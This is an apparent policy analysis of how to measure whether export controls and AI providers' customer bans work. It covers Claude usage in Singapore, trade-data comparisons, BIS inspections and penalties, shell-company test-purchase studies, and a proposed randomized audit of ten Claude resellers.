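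Without such a sample, people tend to rely on national totals. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. Resale to China could explain this, but many multinational companies also run their Asian business from Singapore, and its own programmers may use Claude a lot. Any resale would also raise use per person more in a country with a small population. A relay that opened 20,000 accounts would add more than three per 1,000 residents in Singapore, which has about 6 million people, but only 0.07 per 1,000 in Indonesia.

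Singapore and Shanghai keep the same time, so the time of day can't separate these explanations, but public holidays might. Mainland China takes most of the first week of October off and Singapore doesn't, so a sharp drop in Singapore's use that week would suggest that many of the users were in China. This would still be weak evidence, since hobbyists may use Claude more when they are off work.

Audit coverage is easy to calculate but is weak evidence on its own that the controls work. If a provider audited nine of its ten resellers, coverage would be 90%, but barred applicants could all go to the tenth.

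### Trade figures and inspections

Customs records make diversion of goods easier to study. In February 2022 the United States imposed strict controls on exports to Russia and Belarus. An analyst who suspected that goods were still reaching Russia through a neighboring country could compare that country's imports of restricted and unrestricted products before and after the controls.

Suppose a country bordering Russia increased its imports of restricted machine parts from $10 million to $50 million a year, while its imports of similar unrestricted parts rose by half. If the restricted parts had also grown by half, they would have reached $15 million. The other $35 million is an estimate of diversion to Russia. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that imports of both kinds of parts would have grown at the same rate without the controls. That assumption would be wrong if,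 for instance, a new factory in the bordering country needed the restricted parts. The analyst could check it by looking at imports of the same parts into countries far from Russia.

Customs records don't cover prompts sent to hosted models, so outsiders can't use this method for them. But a provider could apply it to its own records. If Claude use in Singapore jumped after Anthropic's ownership ban of September 2025 while use in comparable cities didn't, barred customers might have moved there. The comparison works only if the provider kept records from before the ban.

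The published case for the November 2026 chip rule has no such baseline. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for calling Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil high-risk. Outsiders will therefore have trouble telling whether the new licenses reduce diversion there.

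BIS also inspects some goods directly through end-use checks, in which an official confirms that a foreign buyer is genuine before a shipment or that the goods are where they should be afterward. BIS completed more than 1,440 of these checks in 60 countries in one year, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026) found that checks after shipment cover less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year.

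End-use checks also matter less if nobody acts on the results. In an audit of the Russia and Belarus controls, Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for these checks and didn't always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable result. A count of completed checks would not show either problem.

A failure rate would be more informative. The State Department publishes one for weapons exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that fewer than a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable. Officials have good reason to check the most suspicious cases, and if they do, the rate for all weapons exports is much lower. A few random checks each year would show how much lower. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) says that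 a 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on checks related to its Entity List and its list of military end users, so BIS could calculate a similar rate for those checks.

### Staff and penalties

| BIS enforcement | Mid-2025 | July 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |
| Annual budget | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |

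The 2025 figures come from the bureau's budget document, and the others come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's (2026) prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The growth abroad may be smaller than it looks, because the budget document's figure covers "Export Control Officers", while Kessler's covers all "enforcement officials" overseas, which could be a wider group. In an undated article, *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, the Heritage Foundation complains that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If that is still roughly true, the same officer would have to help check compliance with the new license requirements in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

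Agents in the United States are also overloaded. Field agents average 23 cases each, according to the 2025 budget document, compared with 6 to 10 for agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, though an agency that wants more money has a reason to stress its workload. GAO raised a separate concern, that BIS grew from 403 funded positions to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024 without a long-term plan for the staff it needed.

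A few large cases determine the annual total of BIS penalties, so changes in that total are weak evidence about enforcement. Kessler cited the rise from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 as evidence that enforcement had improved, but one settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, came to $252 million. Penalties had fallen by about 95% in 2024 because BIS had fined the disk-drive company Seagate $300 million in April 2023, and that drop did not show that exporters had become more honest. The number of cases BIS closes and the time each takes would probably be better measures of its capacity.

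None of the cases Kessler described concerned access to a hosted model. Applied Materials paid penalties over shipments of chipmaking equipment, Cadence over chip design software, and Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software. He also mentioned an indictment charging three people with diverting servers. Kessler listed landmark cases rather than every penalty, so his testimony doesn't rule out a smaller case against a provider, cloud platform or reseller over access to a model.

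BIS has also had few opportunities to bring an enforcement case. OpenAI's and Google's sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries were reportedly lawful, and the license requirement for Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. BIS cannot fine anyone solely for breaching Anthropic's terms. A lack of penalties would therefore be poor evidence that sellers of hosted models are careful.

### How the shell company experiment worked

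Test purchases avoid the main problem with using bans and fines as measures, because the tester knows how many barred customers applied. In *Global Shell Games*, the best example of the method, Findley and colleagues invented 21 consultants and sent each company-formation firm a randomly chosen version of an email. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In others, he worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, a profile that international guidelines treat as a warning sign for terrorist financing.

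The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Two people coded every reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The table gives the results for the three profiles in the international sample.

| Profile | Emails | Offer without ID | Uncertified ID required | Certified ID required | Refusal | No reply |
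|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

The supposed procurement consultant should have faced more questions than the Norwegian, but fewer firms asked the consultant for certified ID. Firms were more careful when an inquiry suggested a risk of terrorism, mostly by not answering it. Across the study, 48% of the firms' replies fell short of the international standard and 22% required no ID.

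To test whether silence was a polite refusal, the researchers sent the firms that had never replied a harmless email asking whether they were still in business. In the international sample, 91% did not answer that email either, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

The finding that firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries has held up fairly well. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) reached the same conclusion in a journal article based on 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The size of the gap is less certain. The original report gave a figure of 7.8 approaches per untraceable company for developed countries, but Findley and colleagues later gave about 10 for rich OECD countries, which is still far below the figure for tax havens.

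Poorer countries complied more often than rich ones, so cost doesn't seem to explain the rich countries' failures. Findley and colleagues blame a lack of will. Many countries, including the United States, didn't license company-formation firms, while several countries that did regulate them complied almost perfectly. Tax havens had also come under years of pressure from larger countries to tighten their rules.

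The experiment's country figures cover only firms that advertise online, because the researchers found the firms through Google searches. The researchers also stopped once they had an offer, because signing documents in a false name would have been a crime. Some firms that offered a company without ID might have asked for it before completing the sale.

### What applies to hosted models

The most worrying result for AI providers is that firms paid so little attention to warning signs. A later experiment found much the same at banks, whose know-your-customer checks AI providers are now copying. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) describes how the researchers formed real shell companies and tried to open accounts for them at all the world's internationally connected banks. The banks treated companies that looked like obvious risks nearly the same as those that looked innocent,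 and offering more money made little difference. The researchers suspect that banks follow fixed routines whoever the customer is. A reseller could likewise collect every document on a provider's list and still approve a company whose documents name a barred owner.

Official records can't always make up for this. OpenAI may compare a business customer's details with registration records, but a match proves little if nobody checked the original entry. Britain's company register, for example, listed one owner as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Findley and colleagues noted in 2022 that the register required owners to declare themselves but did not require proof.

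The country ranking is less likely to apply to AI resellers. A company-formation firm in Delaware mainly has to follow local law, while a reseller of Claude in Delaware or Jersey also has to follow Anthropic's rules and can lose access to the model if it breaks them. A provider can also correct a mistake after the sale by closing the account, whereas an untraceable company may stay in use for years. Weak checks on new companies in the United States still matter to providers, because resellers can apply through American shell companies.

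### An audit of ten intermediaries

An independent auditor could test ten intermediaries that sell Claude for Anthropic by setting up 20 companies barred by Anthropic's rules. Each company would apply once to every intermediary, making 200 applications. The companies would have to be real, with cooperating owners in Shanghai, because forged papers would be illegal and would test whether intermediaries can detect forgeries rather than whether they can identify barred customers. Anthropic's contracts with the intermediaries should permit unannounced tests.

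| Five companies of each kind | What a careful seller would do |
|---|---|
| Registered in Shanghai | Read the address |
| Registered in Singapore, with a Shanghai parent named on the application | Look up the parent |
| Registered in Singapore, with a 60% Shanghai parent not named on the application | Ask who owns the company |
| Registered in Singapore, with a Shanghai parent that owns 60% through a Singapore holding company | Ask who owns the owner |

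The auditor would randomize the order in which each company approaches the intermediaries, the date of each application and the amount of use it requests. Otherwise one intermediary might receive most of its applications during a holiday, when a temporary employee handles them. Random order also shows whether intermediaries warn each other, since a company's later applications should then fail more often than its earlier ones. Because all ten intermediaries receive applications from the same 20 companies, a difference between two of them can't come from one having received harder cases.

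An intermediary fails a test if it gives the company working access to Claude, even if it closes the account a week later. The auditor would record how long the account lasted and how much usage it allowed, but send only one harmless request. If the intermediary asks for documents, the company answers truthfully and the test continues until the intermediary grants or refuses access. If an intermediary doesn't reply, an eligible company should send a similar inquiry. Silence counts as a refusal only if the intermediary answers the eligible company.

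The auditor should also send each intermediary applications from five eligible companies, 50 in all. Otherwise, an intermediary could get a perfect score on the 200 tests by refusing everyone, including lawful customers.

With only 20 tests per intermediary, the results are imprecise. The intervals below use the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the simplest formula.

| Tests failed | Estimated failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
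|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 40 of 200, all ten intermediaries | 20% | 15% to 26% |

An intermediary with a perfect score could therefore still be letting through one barred applicant in seven. Between two equally careful intermediaries, a gap at least as large as two failed tests against eight would appear about 6% of the time. The interval for all 200 tests is much narrower, but it applies only to these ten intermediaries. If Anthropic had picked them from 200 resellers, an estimate for all 200 resellers would also have to allow for differences between them.

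The worst intermediary's failure rate matters more than the overall average, but 20 tests per intermediary are too few to identify the worst one reliably. If all ten had a true failure rate of 20%, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one failed seven or more tests. Anthropic shouldn't drop an intermediary on that evidence. It should instead run another 80 tests on each of the three worst and judge them only on the new results, since they may have ranked among the worst by chance. An intermediary that failed 16 of the 80 would have an interval of 13% to 30%.

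The results for each kind of company may be more useful than the overall result. A reseller that read applications carefully but never asked about owners would refuse the ten companies with a Shanghai address or a named parent and accept the other ten. Its failure rate would be 50%, and it could probably catch half of the failures by adding one question about shareholders to its form.
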